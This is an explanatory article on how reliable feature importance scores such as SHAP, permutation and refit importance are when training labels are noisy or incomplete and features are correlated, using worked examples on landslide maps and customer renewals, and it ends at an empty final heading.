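# How reliable feature importance scores are when training labels are biased or incomplete and features are correlated

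## What a feature importance score measures

A feature importance score measures how much one input of a predictive model, called a feature, contributes to the model's predictions. The fitted parameters of boosted decision trees and neural networks don't show people how these models combine their inputs, so analysts use importance scores, also called attributions, to learn which inputs a model depends on. Local scores describe a single prediction, such as one applicant's credit rating, while global scores describe a model's predictions or accuracy over a whole dataset. The best-known family of scores is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017.

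Feature importance scores describe one fitted model, but people often read them as facts about the world. A bar chart of scores from a heart-disease model looks like a list of what causes heart disease. Many errors can arise between collecting the patients' data and producing the chart.

### From the true outcome to the score

The true outcome is the event or condition of interest, whether or not anyone recorded it. The recorded label is what the training data contain about that outcome, including any omissions and mistakes. A learning algorithm fits a model to the recorded labels, and an attribution method then computes scores from the model without using the true outcome.

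In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-inventor Scott Lundberg, simulated a company that wants to keep its subscribers. They wrote the rule that decides who renews, generated 10,000 customers from it, and trained XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on eight features. The features SHAP ranked highest were the customer's discount, the advertising money spent on the customer and the number of bugs the customer had reported. The model predicted that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew and that customers with bigger discounts were less likely to.

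The group wrote the rule that determines renewal, so they could compare the importance scores with each feature's actual effect. Under this rule, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, but running into one lowers it. Discounts raise renewal a little, and advertising has no effect.

SHAP had described the model correctly. The odd results for bugs and discounts came from how customers and sales staff behave. People who need the product use it more, so they encounter and report more bugs, while sales staff give the largest discounts to the customers they expect to lose. Need for the product was not among the features, so the model used bugs and discounts as proxies for it. The advertising result came from how XGBoost fitted the model. In the simulation, ad spending depends on a customer's monthly usage and the time since their last upgrade. XGBoost favours simple models, so it used ad spending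 in place of these two features, which do affect renewal.

The simulated labels were all correct. Suppose instead that the billing system misses renewals made by phone. Of 100 customers who got a sales call, 80 renew, and of 100 who got none, 60 renew. If 40 of the called customers renew by phone, the data show only 40 renewals among called customers and 60 among the others. A model with the call as its only feature then predicts 0.4 for a called customer instead of the correct 0.8, and the average prediction drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The call's contribution, measured as the prediction for a called customer minus the average, changes from +0.1 to −0.1. Testing the model on records that also omit phone renewals would not reveal the mistake.

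A feature's importance also depends on which score is used. Ad spending ranked near the top by SHAP, but it would probably score low under a method that removes the feature and retrains the model, because usage and upgrade date carry nearly the same information.

### Three questions

Much of the confusion about feature importance scores comes from not distinguishing between the features a model uses, the features that predict the recorded label, and the features that are related to the true outcome.

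The first question is about a mathematical function. Anyone who can run the model can in principle answer it exactly, and the answer holds even if the model is bad.

The second is about the data, and it can mean either whether a feature predicts the label on its own or whether it improves the prediction once the other features are known. A feature can do one without the other. Suppose the features are two fair coin flips and the label is 1 when they differ. Neither coin helps predict the label alone, but the two together determine it. Now suppose the features are a measurement and a noisy copy of it, and only the original determines the label. The copy predicts the label well alone but adds nothing once the original is known. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, point out that no single score can reveal both kinds of association.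 A doctor who wants to know which blood markers go with a disease needs the first kind, while one who wants to drop an expensive test needs to know whether it adds anything to the other tests.

Answering the third question requires knowing how outcomes were recorded as labels, and importance methods provide no information about that. The second and third questions have the same answer if the records are complete and correct, but the answers may differ if the labels record arrests rather than crimes, or diagnoses rather than illnesses. Identifying causes requires still more information. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, prove that "unrelated to the outcome" and "without effect on the outcome" are equivalent when the feature's values are randomly assigned, as in a clinical trial. Most training data do not come from random assignment.

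Their paper sorts methods by how they define an irrelevant feature. It also distinguishes the kind of irrelevance a method is meant to detect from the kind that a score of zero establishes, which differ for most methods.

### The Shapley value and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a payout among players. For a prediction, the players are the features of one case. Let $p$ be the number of features, and let $v(S)$ be the expected prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

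$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,p\}\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in the expected prediction when feature $j$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. So the Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orderings.

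Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values*, from an online book on interpretable machine learning, has an example with apartment prices. A model predicts €300,000 for a flat when its average prediction is €310,000. A possible division of the difference is +€30,000 for the park nearby, +€10,000 for the floor area, nothing for being on the second floor and −€50,000 for the ban on cats. These add up to −€10,000, as they have to, because Shapley values obey

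$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's prediction for the case and $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ its average prediction. The usual name for this property is efficiency. It ties the scores together: if the average prediction moves, at least one contribution has to move as well.

The other property to keep in mind is linearity. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs:

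$$\phi_j(af+bg)=a\,\phi_j(f)+b\,\phi_j(g).$$

One can therefore compute scores for each tree of a random forest and average them. If one writes a faulty model as the correct function plus an error, its scores are the scores of the correct function plus the scores of the error. Both equations require the same reference data throughout.

A model needs a value for every input, so the usual way to treat a feature as "unknown" is to fill it in with values from reference cases, called the background data, and average the predictions. The choice of background data can change the explanation. Molnar explains why a model gives a male Adelie penguin only a 0.21 probability of being female. The reason is its body weight when the background data contains only other Adelies, but the explanation is different when it contains penguins of all species.

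Marginal SHAP draws the absent features without regard to the present ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{-S})\bigr],$$

with $x_S$ the known values and $X_{-S}$ the drawn ones. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_j$ the result is simply $\phi_j=\beta_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$. Conditional SHAP draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

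Conditional and marginal SHAP values agree when features are independent but can divide the credit quite differently when features are correlated. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) recounts that the original proposal was the conditional version, but the most common software now uses the marginal one. For a global score, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP value over all cases, $\mathbb{E}|\phi_j(X)|$.

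Whitehouse and colleagues also distinguish two quantities called SHAP. One explains the fitted model, and the other explains the true regression function, $\mu_0(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$, which is the average label among cases with features $x$ and is not known exactly. Substituting the fitted model for $\mu_0$ and averaging doesn't give valid confidence intervals for the second quantity unless the model's error shrinks faster than flexible models can achieve. Whitehouse and colleagues derive corrections that do give valid intervals. But $Y$ is still the label in the data, so the corrected version doesn't account for unrecorded cases either.

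### Permutation, refit and gradient scores

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when one shuffles a feature's values among the cases. With $L$ for the loss, a measure of prediction error, and $\tilde X_j$ for the shuffled feature, it is

$$\mathrm{PI}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr].$$

The model stays fixed. Labels enter only through the error, and a large value means that this model's accuracy depends on the feature.

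A feature can have a non-zero importance score even if it is unrelated to the label. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which the label $Y$ and a feature $X_1$ are independent, each with variance 1, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model predicts $x_1-x_2$. On the unshuffled data the two features cancel, so the model always predicts 0 and its expected squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks the cancellation and raises the error to 3, which gives $X_1$ an importance of 2. A non-zero score does show that a feature is related to the label if the feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same label, but this is a demanding condition. A score of zero does not prove that a feature is unrelated to the label, since the model may have missed a real association.

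Refit importance is the rise in error when one removes a feature and trains the model again:

$$\mathrm{RI}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr],$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the newly trained model. The literature also calls it LOCO or LOFO, for leaving one covariate or feature out. It measures what a feature adds to the prediction of the recorded label beyond the remaining features. In *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, another chapter of Molnar's book, temperature is among the most important features in a model of bicycle rentals. After Molnar adds an exact copy of the temperature column, both columns score almost zero, though the new model surely relies on temperature.

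The answer also depends on the kind of model. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which the label equals $X_1^2$ and the features are $X_1$, which is distributed symmetrically around zero, and $X_2=X_1^2$. Without $X_2$, a linear model can't predict the label, but a more flexible model would lose nothing because $X_1$ contains all the information in $X_2$.

Gradient scores measure how fast the model's output changes as a feature changes. The simplest, the saliency score, is $|\partial f(x)/\partial x_j|$ at the case itself. Gradient × input multiplies the signed slope by the feature's distance from a baseline $x'_j$, for instance a black pixel. Integrated gradients average the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the case:

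$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

The averaging matters when a model's prediction is highly confident. Raskutti and colleagues found that, among images of handwritten zeros, saliency scores were near zero for the images the model classified most confidently, because small changes to them no longer affected the output. Integrated gradients still produced a clear pattern for these images.

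| Score | What goes into it | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP of a fitted model | Model, background data | How this model's prediction differs from its average, feature by feature |
| Conditional SHAP of a fitted model | Model, background data, dependence among features | The same, mixed with what the features reveal about one another |
| Permutation importance | Model, recorded labels | How far this model's accuracy depends on the feature |
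| Refit importance | Learning algorithm, recorded labels | What the feature adds to prediction of the recorded label |
| Gradient scores | Model, sometimes a baseline | How this model's output responds to the feature |

None of these scores shows how a feature relates to the true outcome unless we make further assumptions. The methods can also disagree with each other, even when the model fits well. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals. The model explained 90% of the variance, but permutation and refit importance ranked temperature, season, humidity and the time since the start of the data in different orders.

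### How often studies read the model as the world

A review of business research, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), counted how often published papers treat explanations of a model as findings about the world. It covered 181 papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it. SHAP appeared in 94% of the papers and LIME in 13%, and some used both. Human coders and a language model classified the papers, and the reviewers then settled the disagreements.

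Of the papers, 97.8% ranked features by strength, and 75.4% interpreted the direction of their influence. Both can be correct descriptions of a model, as when a paper says that a model predicts more renewals for customers who report bugs. The reviewers objected to claims about the outcome instead of the prediction, for example that a positive SHAP value means a variable "has a facilitative effect" on the outcome. They found such claims in 42.5% of the papers.

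The rate was 16.1% in the 56 papers from leading journals (9 papers), compared with 54% in the other 125 (about 68 papers). Stricter refereeing may help, but better journals also attract more careful authors, and the review provides no way to separate the two effects. These percentages are for business research and may well differ in medicine or ecology.

### Misordered features with perfect labels

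Some critics think SHAP can fail even on the first question. Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) argue this in *Explainability is Not a Game*, using a decision tree small enough to check by hand.

A college uses a decision tree to predict how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, from 0 to 7. The tree's three features are honours status, home (urban or non-urban) and field of study (humanities, arts or sciences). It predicts 1 for every honours student. It predicts 0 for all other students except those in arts, who get 4 if their home is non-urban and 7 if it is urban. For an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of 1, so changing the home or field would not affect it.

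The model predicts 1 for this student and 1.42 on average over all 12 possible students, so SHAP divides a difference of −0.42 among the three features. The effect of learning that the student is in the honours programme depends on what is already known. It lowers the expected prediction from 1.42 to 1 if nothing else is known, and from 1.67 to 1 if only the urban home is known. It raises the expected prediction from 0.50 to 1 if the field is known to be sciences, whether or not the home is also known. With the Shapley weights, these changes cancel exactly, so honours status scores 0. The urban home scores +0.08 and sciences scores −0.50.

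If the tree now predicts 2 and 3 for the non-honours arts students instead of 4 and 7, nothing changes for any honours student, yet the scores become 0.28, 0.03 and −0.22, and honours status now ranks first. According to Marques-Silva and Huang, the problem arises because the formula averages over all subsets of known features and uses the numerical values of the classes.

SHAP's arithmetic is correct here. It divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and predictions for other students belong in that average. Marques-Silva and Huang use a different criterion. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of feature values that guarantees the predicted class. SHAP was not designed to measure this, but most readers take a score of 0 to mean that a feature does not matter, which is wrong in this example. Raskutti and colleagues make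 the general point that a feature that never changes $v(S)$ gets a Shapley value of zero, but so can a feature whose contributions cancel.

Complete reversals, in which every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature has a nonzero score, may be rare. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all the non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features and found none, though more than 99% showed at least one of the lesser disagreements on their list. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a family of continuous models with misleading scores. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a new definition of SHAP scores meant to remove the flaw, and reports that the standard SHAP software gave misleading rankings in almost all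 its tests. Those rankings were judged against the new definition, so the result mainly shows that the software and the new definition measure different things.

A score that is zero for every irrelevant feature and nonzero for every relevant one would show which features are relevant, but computing it would be at least as hard as deciding whether a feature is relevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that this decision is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, so no known method makes it quickly in every case.

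## How label errors pass into the scores

A model trained on recorded labels learns to predict those labels rather than the true outcomes. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the true outcome is positive for a case with features $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the probability that such a case is labeled positive. For the customers who got a sales call in the phone-renewal example, $q$ was 0.8 and $m$ was 0.4. With enough data, a flexible model comes close to $m$, and its SHAP scores come close to those of $m$.

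One can always split $m$ into a multiple of the truth and a remainder:

$$m(x)=a\,q(x)+b(x),\qquad a>0.$$

Because Shapley values are linear, the scores split in the same way:

$$\phi_j(m)=a\,\phi_j(q)+\phi_j(b).$$

*Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to online shopping, where a purchase, a star rating or a language model's profile of a user stands in for what the user likes. The paper places no restriction on $b$, so the equation covers every kind of label error.

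If $b$ is constant, it adds nothing to any score, because it shifts each prediction and the average prediction by the same amount. Every score is then $a$ times its true value, and the signs and the order of the features are correct. If $b$ varies with a feature, that feature's score partly reflects how people recorded the outcome. Marginal SHAP limits this error to the features that $b$ depends on, while conditional SHAP can also spread it to features correlated with them.

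### Random flips

Suppose that clerks enter a fraction $r_0$ of the true negatives as positive and a fraction $r_1$ of the true positives as negative, whatever the features of the case. Then

$$m(x)=(1-r_1)\,q(x)+r_0\,(1-q(x))=r_0+(1-r_0-r_1)\,q(x).$$

Here $b$ is the constant $r_0$. With $r_0=0.1$ and $r_1=0.2$, every SHAP score is 0.7 times its true value. If the loss is squared error and the model equals $m$, a feature's permutation importance is the average squared change in $m$ from shuffling the feature, so it falls to $0.7^2=0.49$ of its true value. The label errors don't change the order of the features under either method.

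Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) tested random label flips on simulated data in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*. In one setting, they generated 1,000 cases with two uncorrelated features, only one of which determined the label, and flipped none, 25% or 50% of the labels. They then trained a decision tree and a random forest and computed each feature's share of the model's built-in importance. In the tree, the relevant feature's share was 1.0 with either no labels or 25% flipped, but 0.39 with 50% flipped. In the forest, it fell from 0.84 to 0.77 to 0.55.

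The formula explains this pattern. Flipping 25% of the labels in both directions makes $a$ equal to 0.5, which halves all the scores but does not change their shares. Flipping 50% makes $a$ zero, so the labels contain no information about the outcome and the model fits chance patterns.

If more than half the labels are wrong, $a$ is negative, so the scores grow again with their signs reversed. *On the Robustness of Post-hoc GNN Explainers to Label Noise* (2023) reports something similar for graph neural networks, which are models that make predictions about graphs such as molecules. A measure of how well explanations pick out the parts that matter to a prediction dropped substantially with 20% or fewer of the labels flipped. It gradually returned to about its original level past 50%, because the models had learned to predict the reverse labels from the right features.

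Randomly flipped training labels can change a classifier's feature importance scores without changing the classes it predicts. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) shows that a random forest trained on enough data predicts the same classes when fewer than half the labels are flipped symmetrically, because the majority label in each group of similar cases stays the same. The predicted probabilities still move towards 0.5, and the SHAP scores for those probabilities shrink as a result.

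### Missing positives

Many datasets have few false positives but miss many true cases. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, define the recording probability $e(x)$ as the chance that a true positive with features $x$ has a positive label. With no false positives,

$$m(x)=e(x)\,q(x).$$

If $e$ is the same for every case, then $a=e$ and $b=0$. Bekker and colleagues argue that $e$ usually varies. A medical record lists a disease only if the patient saw a doctor, which depends on how bad the symptoms were and on the patient's social and economic position. A model with income among its features would then give income a nonzero score even if the disease were equally common at all incomes.

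Consider a map of landslides with two features, a steep slope and a nearby road. Each is present (1) at half the places, independently of the other. Landslides depend only on slope, and recording depends only on the road, since people notice the landslides that they drive past:

$$q=0.1+0.4\cdot\text{slope},\qquad e=0.25+0.75\cdot\text{road}.$$

At a steep place near a road, the true probability is 0.5 and the average over all places is 0.3. The true scores are therefore 0.2 for slope and 0 for the road.

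The recorded probability at the same place is also 0.5, because people record every landslide near a road. But the average recorded probability is only $0.625\times0.3=0.1875$. If one knows only that the slope is steep, the expected prediction is $0.625\times0.5=0.3125$, and if one knows only that there is a road, it is $1\times0.3=0.3$. Averaging over the two orders in which one can learn the features gives

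$$\phi_{\text{slope}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.3125-0.1875)+(0.5-0.3)\bigr]=0.1625,$$

$$\phi_{\text{road}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.3-0.1875)+(0.5-0.3125)\bigr]=0.15.$$

The road is unrelated to landslides, but its importance score is nearly as high as the slope's. If people instead recorded 62.5% of landslides everywhere, the same average rate, slope would score 0.125 and the road 0.

The global scores are just as misleading. Averaged over the four kinds of place, the absolute SHAP value is 0.125 for slope and 0.1125 for the road. Permutation importance, again with squared error, is 0.0425 for slope and 0.037 for the road, whereas the true values are 0.08 and 0. If people record only a tenth of the landslides away from roads instead of a quarter, the road even scores higher than slope at the steep place near a road, with 0.18 against 0.155.

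Slope's score is wrong too, although recording doesn't depend on slope. With $a$ set to the average recording probability of 0.625, the remainder is $b=(e-0.625)\,q$, which varies with slope because it contains $q$. Slope's score of 0.1625 consists of 0.125 from the truth and 0.0375 from the remainder.

Nobody can detect the error from the records alone. Positive labels appear at 50% of steep places with a road, 12.5% of steep places without one, 10% of flat places with a road and 2.5% of flat places without one. In a different region, landslides might depend only on the road, with a probability of 0.5 near roads and 0.125 elsewhere, and people might record every landslide on steep ground but only a fifth of those on flat ground. The four percentages would be exactly the same, even though slope and road have swapped roles. Nobody could therefore tell the two regions apart by collecting more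 data of this kind or by testing a model on held-out records.

Bekker and colleagues state that if any case can have any recording probability, a missing label can mean either that the event was unlikely or that people were unlikely to record it. Zhang and colleagues prove a corresponding result for scores: one set of labels with unrestricted error is not enough to determine the true attribution. Narrowing it down requires outside knowledge, such as an estimate of $e$ or several proxy labels with different errors.

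Applied studies sometimes consider missing positives. *AI-Derived Reproductive Phenotypes and Explainable ML for Concurrent Early Multimorbidity* (2026), which uses SHAP to rank features that predict having several chronic conditions, warns that its list of five conditions misses part of the true disease burden. Its simple correction divides the recorded prevalence by a single detection rate (a constant $e$), which changes the estimated prevalence but not the order of the features. The study also considers detection rates that differ between people, which can change the order. Such differences can also distort comparisons between groups, as Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) show for relative disease prevalence in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*.

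False positives can also follow a pattern. Machine-learning researchers use the term instance-dependent label noise for errors whose probability varies from case to case. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that people mislabel ambiguous cases more often than easy ones. If radiologists make more mistakes on blurry scans, for example, a model with blur as a feature will use it to predict the label, even if blur is unrelated to disease.

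### Probabilities, logs and log-odds

The results above are for SHAP scores of probabilities. On the log scale, missing positives have a simpler effect, because the product becomes a sum:

$$\log m(x)=\log e(x)+\log q(x).$$

At the steep place near a road, slope's score is now $\tfrac12\ln5=0.805$, which is its true score on this scale. The road's score is $\tfrac12\ln4=0.693$, which comes entirely from recording. The two parts separate because $q$ depends only on slope and $e$ depends only on the road. If one feature affected both $q$ and $e$, its score would be the sum of the two effects. A constant $e$ adds a constant to $\log m$ and changes no score.

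Analysts rarely use the log scale, though. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) points out that one can explain the same classifier's log-odds, its probabilities or its loss. For boosted trees the usual choice is log-odds, since that is the quantity the trees add up to. Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, also use log-odds when they measure how far scores shift between similar cases. For missing positives, the log-odds are

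$$\log\frac{m}{1-m}=\log e+\log q-\log(1-e\,q).$$

The last term mixes recording with the truth, so neither of the simple results holds.

| Scores at a steep place near a road | Probability: slope, road | Log: slope, road | Log-odds: slope, road |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 0.2, 0 | 0.805, 0 | 1.099, 0 |
| Records with constant $e=0.625$ | 0.125, 0 | 0.805, 0 | 0.960, 0 |
| Records with $e$ depending on the road | 0.1625, 0.15 | 0.805, 0.693 | 1.039, 0.913 |

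Even a constant $e$ can change the order of features on the log-odds scale. Raising $q$ from 0.1 to 0.5 or from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.20 to the true log-odds. With $e=0.625$, the first increase shrinks to 1.92 and the second to 1.04. A feature that matters mostly among high-risk cases therefore loses more of its score than one that matters mostly among low-risk cases. When the outcome is rare everywhere, $1-eq$ is close to 1 and log-odds are close to log probabilities, so the problem is smaller for rare diseases than for common ones. Random flips also distort log-odds unevenly.

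### Small samples and memorised errors

The analysis so far assumes that the model equals $m$, but real models learn from a limited number of cases. When 25% of labels flip at random in both directions, the differences between groups of cases are half as large, but the labels vary at least as much as before. Measuring a difference with the same relative precision then takes at least four times as many cases. In a dataset of fixed size, features with similar scores will often swap places, even though random flips preserve their order in the formula.

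Models can also memorise wrong labels. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses a two-layer neural network trained on inputs that each have a random part and an informative part, which depends on the true class. Early in training, the network relies mainly on the informative part. It classifies all the correctly labelled cases correctly and assigns the mislabelled cases to their true classes. As training continues and the loss approaches zero, the network fits some of the wrong labels by memorising the random parts of those cases.

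The paper tracks the network's weights and doesn't compute importance scores, but random inputs should score as important if a model relies on them. Stopping training early prevents this reliance. It wouldn't help with the landslide map, because the road's effect is a regular pattern in the records that a network can learn alongside the effect of slope.

Two experiments suggest how irrelevant features can gain credit, although both varied the number of irrelevant features, not the number of wrong labels. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) found that many random inputs could distort the SHAP ranking of strongly predictive ones. The paper suggests that the networks may use chance patterns in the random inputs to reduce their training error. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added one to ten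 random features for each real one and retrained random forests. SHAP credit shifted towards the random features mainly in cases where the model was uncertain because it had learned too little about those cases.

Analysts of tabular data most often apply SHAP to boosted trees, but *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) says there is relatively little research on how these models handle label noise.

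### Measurements with real label errors

Software engineering offers some of the best evidence on real label errors, because researchers can check the labels afterward. Companies train models to predict which files contain defects, using reports that users and developers file as defects or as something else. In *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation*, Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues studied 3,931 reports from two open-source projects that other researchers had checked by hand. Between 24% and 29% of the reports filed as defects were not defects, while 1% to 2% of the others should have been filed as defects.

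The errors were not random. A model could predict which reports were mislabelled far better than chance, and the most useful predictor was how often the person who filed the report had mislabelled earlier ones. The researchers then trained random forests on clean labels, on labels with the real errors and on labels with the same amount of random error. Of the features in the top group with clean labels, 80% to 85% stayed there with the real errors. Lower groups were much less stable. Between 31% and 75% of features left the second group, and between 38% and 82% left the third.

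Random errors disturbed the rankings more than the real ones did, which seems to contradict the formula. One likely reason is that the real errors were largely unrelated to the model's features. They depended mainly on who filed a report, while the features recorded how often a file had changed and who had written it. If $b$ hardly varies with the features, patterned errors do little systematic damage to the scores, and most of the instability comes from limited data.

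*An extensive empirical study of inconsistent labels in multi-version-project defect data sets* (2021) found larger effects. The researchers looked for files whose defect label changed between versions of a program even though their code did not, and compared models trained on data containing these labels with models trained on cleaned data. Depending on the dataset and the test, 22% to 67% of the features ranked first with clean data lost their rank with the inconsistent labels, as did 34% to 85% of those ranked second and 50% to 100% of those ranked third. Both studies suggest that the top feature is the safest to interpret, but in some of these datasets even the top feature changed more than half the time.

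The scores themselves may not reveal which labels are wrong. *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs* (2025) builds a cleaning method on the idea that wrongly labelled cases have unusual attributions, but *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) gives a reason to doubt this. The 2020 study flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog photographs, then compared the attributions for a mislabelled photograph with those from a model trained with its correct label. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the pairs scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods tested, so a person looking at the attributions would probably not notice the error.

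Accuracy may not reveal the problem either, as in the phone-renewal example. *Impact of Noisy Labels on Dental Deep Learning*, a study of models that detect hardened plaque on X-rays, found that the full harm from noisy training labels appeared only when the test labels were accurate.

Few experiments have measured SHAP scores when labels are missing in a known pattern. The simulation by Zhang and colleagues is close to this, but its bias raises the chance of a positive label for some cases and lowers it for others, instead of only removing positives. In its simpler version, eight features are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the true probability of a positive is $0.5+0.12x_1-0.10x_2$. A biased label source adds $0.18x_3$ to this probability. The formula for linear models gives that source average absolute SHAP values of 0.06 for $x_1$, 0.05 for $x_2$ and 0.09 for $x_3$, so $x_3$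 ranks first even though it affects only the labels and not the true probability.

Fitted models gave nearly the same result as the formula. Zhang and colleagues trained models on 6,000 cases for each of five label sources, three of which shared the bias, and took the median of the five scores for each feature. The score of $x_3$ was 1.57 times the average score of the two real drivers, compared with 1.64 by the formula. The ratio was 0.74 at half the bias strength and 2.38 at one and a half times the strength. A second version, which added the bias on the log-odds scale, gave ratios of 0.65, 1.32 and 1.93 for the three strengths, from weakest to strongest.

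## Experiments with incomplete records and proxy outcomes

Researchers who study landslides, crime and health care have tested what models learn when records are missing or the label measures the wrong thing. They measured odds ratios or prediction accuracy rather than SHAP values, but some of the results apply directly to SHAP values. A logistic regression without interactions is linear on the log-odds scale, so the earlier SHAP formula for linear models applies, and each weight is the logarithm of an odds ratio. Missing records that move an odds ratio from below 1 to above 1 therefore reverse the sign of all that feature's SHAP values. Results about accuracy are more relevant to refit importance, which is a difference in accuracy.

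### Deleting landslides from a map

Geographers usually predict where landslides will happen by training a model on an inventory of past ones. Few inventories are complete, because people who map landslides from aerial photographs miss many under trees, and public reports mostly cover landslides near roads and buildings. Steger, Brenning and colleagues (2018), in *Incompleteness matters*, summarise an experiment in which they created such gaps on purpose.

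They started from 591 mapped landslides in 100 square kilometres of Lower Austria. In separate versions of the experiment, they deleted 20% or 80% of the landslides in forests or in certain municipalities, the latter as if some local authorities had kept worse records than others. The original inventory was already incomplete, because farmers level the ground after a landslide, while the traces in forests survive. They therefore repeated everything on a synthetic map with 2,000 landslides, for which they had set the true effects. In total they compared 34 models.

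The basic model was a logistic regression on slope angle, the direction the slope faces and rock type. With the original inventory, the odds of a landslide (its probability divided by the probability of no landslide) were 7.3 times as high on a slope 10° steeper. Deleting 80% of the forest landslides lowered this odds ratio to 5. Forests in the area tend to stand on steep ground, so the deletions removed many landslides from steep slopes, even though landslides were not selected by slope.

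The 95% confidence intervals of these two odds ratios overlap (5.5 to 9.8 and 3.7 to 7). On the synthetic map, the odds ratio fell from 5.4 to 4, and the intervals did not overlap. Part of that fall came from leaving out land cover, which affects landslides on that map. The fall grew as more forest landslides disappeared.

When the group added land cover as a feature to account for the forests, the odds ratio for slope stayed closer to its original value. But the odds ratio for forest compared with pasture dropped to 0.1, and the resulting map showed forests as safe. On the log-odds scale, the SHAP value for land cover would be 2.3 lower in a forest than on a pasture, a bigger difference than the 2.0 that 10° of slope makes in the original model.

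The municipalities with deleted landslides happened to be drier than the rest. In the original inventory, 50 mm more rain and snow a year went with slightly lower odds of a landslide (odds ratio 0.92). After the group deleted 80% of the landslides in the drier municipalities, the odds ratio rose to 1.86. On the synthetic map, it rose from 0.97 to 1.47. For the Austrian data, the weight of precipitation changes sign, from −0.08 to +0.62, so its average absolute SHAP value over the same places would be more than seven times as large.

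A geologist might well have preferred the false result, because heavy rain does trigger landslides and the slightly negative effect in the original data looked implausible.

The smaller deletions had much less effect. With 20% of the landslides missing, the odds ratios, accuracy and maps mostly stayed close to the originals. The exceptions were in places that had few landslides to begin with.

### Keeping or dropping a bias-describing feature

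Land cover in the forest experiment and precipitation in the municipality experiment are bias-describing features, meaning that they track where labels are missing. The model attributes the missing records to such a feature if analysts include it, and partly to features correlated with it if they leave it out.

A small example shows what happens to SHAP values in each case. Half of all places are steep, and 80% of the steep places and 20% of the flat ones have forest. Landslides depend only on slope, with a probability of 0.5 at steep places and 0.1 at flat ones. People record every landslide in the open and a fifth of those in forests.

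Without the forest feature, a model of the records predicts

$$0.5\times(0.8\times0.2+0.2\times1)=0.18$$

for steep places and

$$0.1\times(0.2\times0.2+0.8\times1)=0.084$$

for flat ones. The average is 0.132, so slope gets a score of 0.048 at a steep place, compared with a true score of 0.2.

With the forest feature, the model predicts 0.1 for a steep place with forest. If one knows only that the place is steep, the expected prediction is 0.3, and if one knows only that it has forest, 0.06. The marginal SHAP values are

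$$\phi_{\text{slope}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.3-0.132)+(0.1-0.06)\bigr]=0.104,$$

$$\phi_{\text{forest}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.06-0.132)+(0.1-0.3)\bigr]=-0.136.$$

| Scores at a steep place with forest | Slope | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 0.2 | 0 |
| Records, with the forest feature | 0.104 | −0.136 |
| Records, without the forest feature | 0.048 | not in the model |

Including forest brings slope's score closer to the truth, but forest itself gets the largest score in the model even though it has no effect on landslides. In this example, including forest also makes the predictions worse. The average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities is 0.065 with forest and 0.051 without it. The choice therefore depends partly on whether one wants a more accurate score for slope or better predictions.

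### Why the worst maps had the best accuracy

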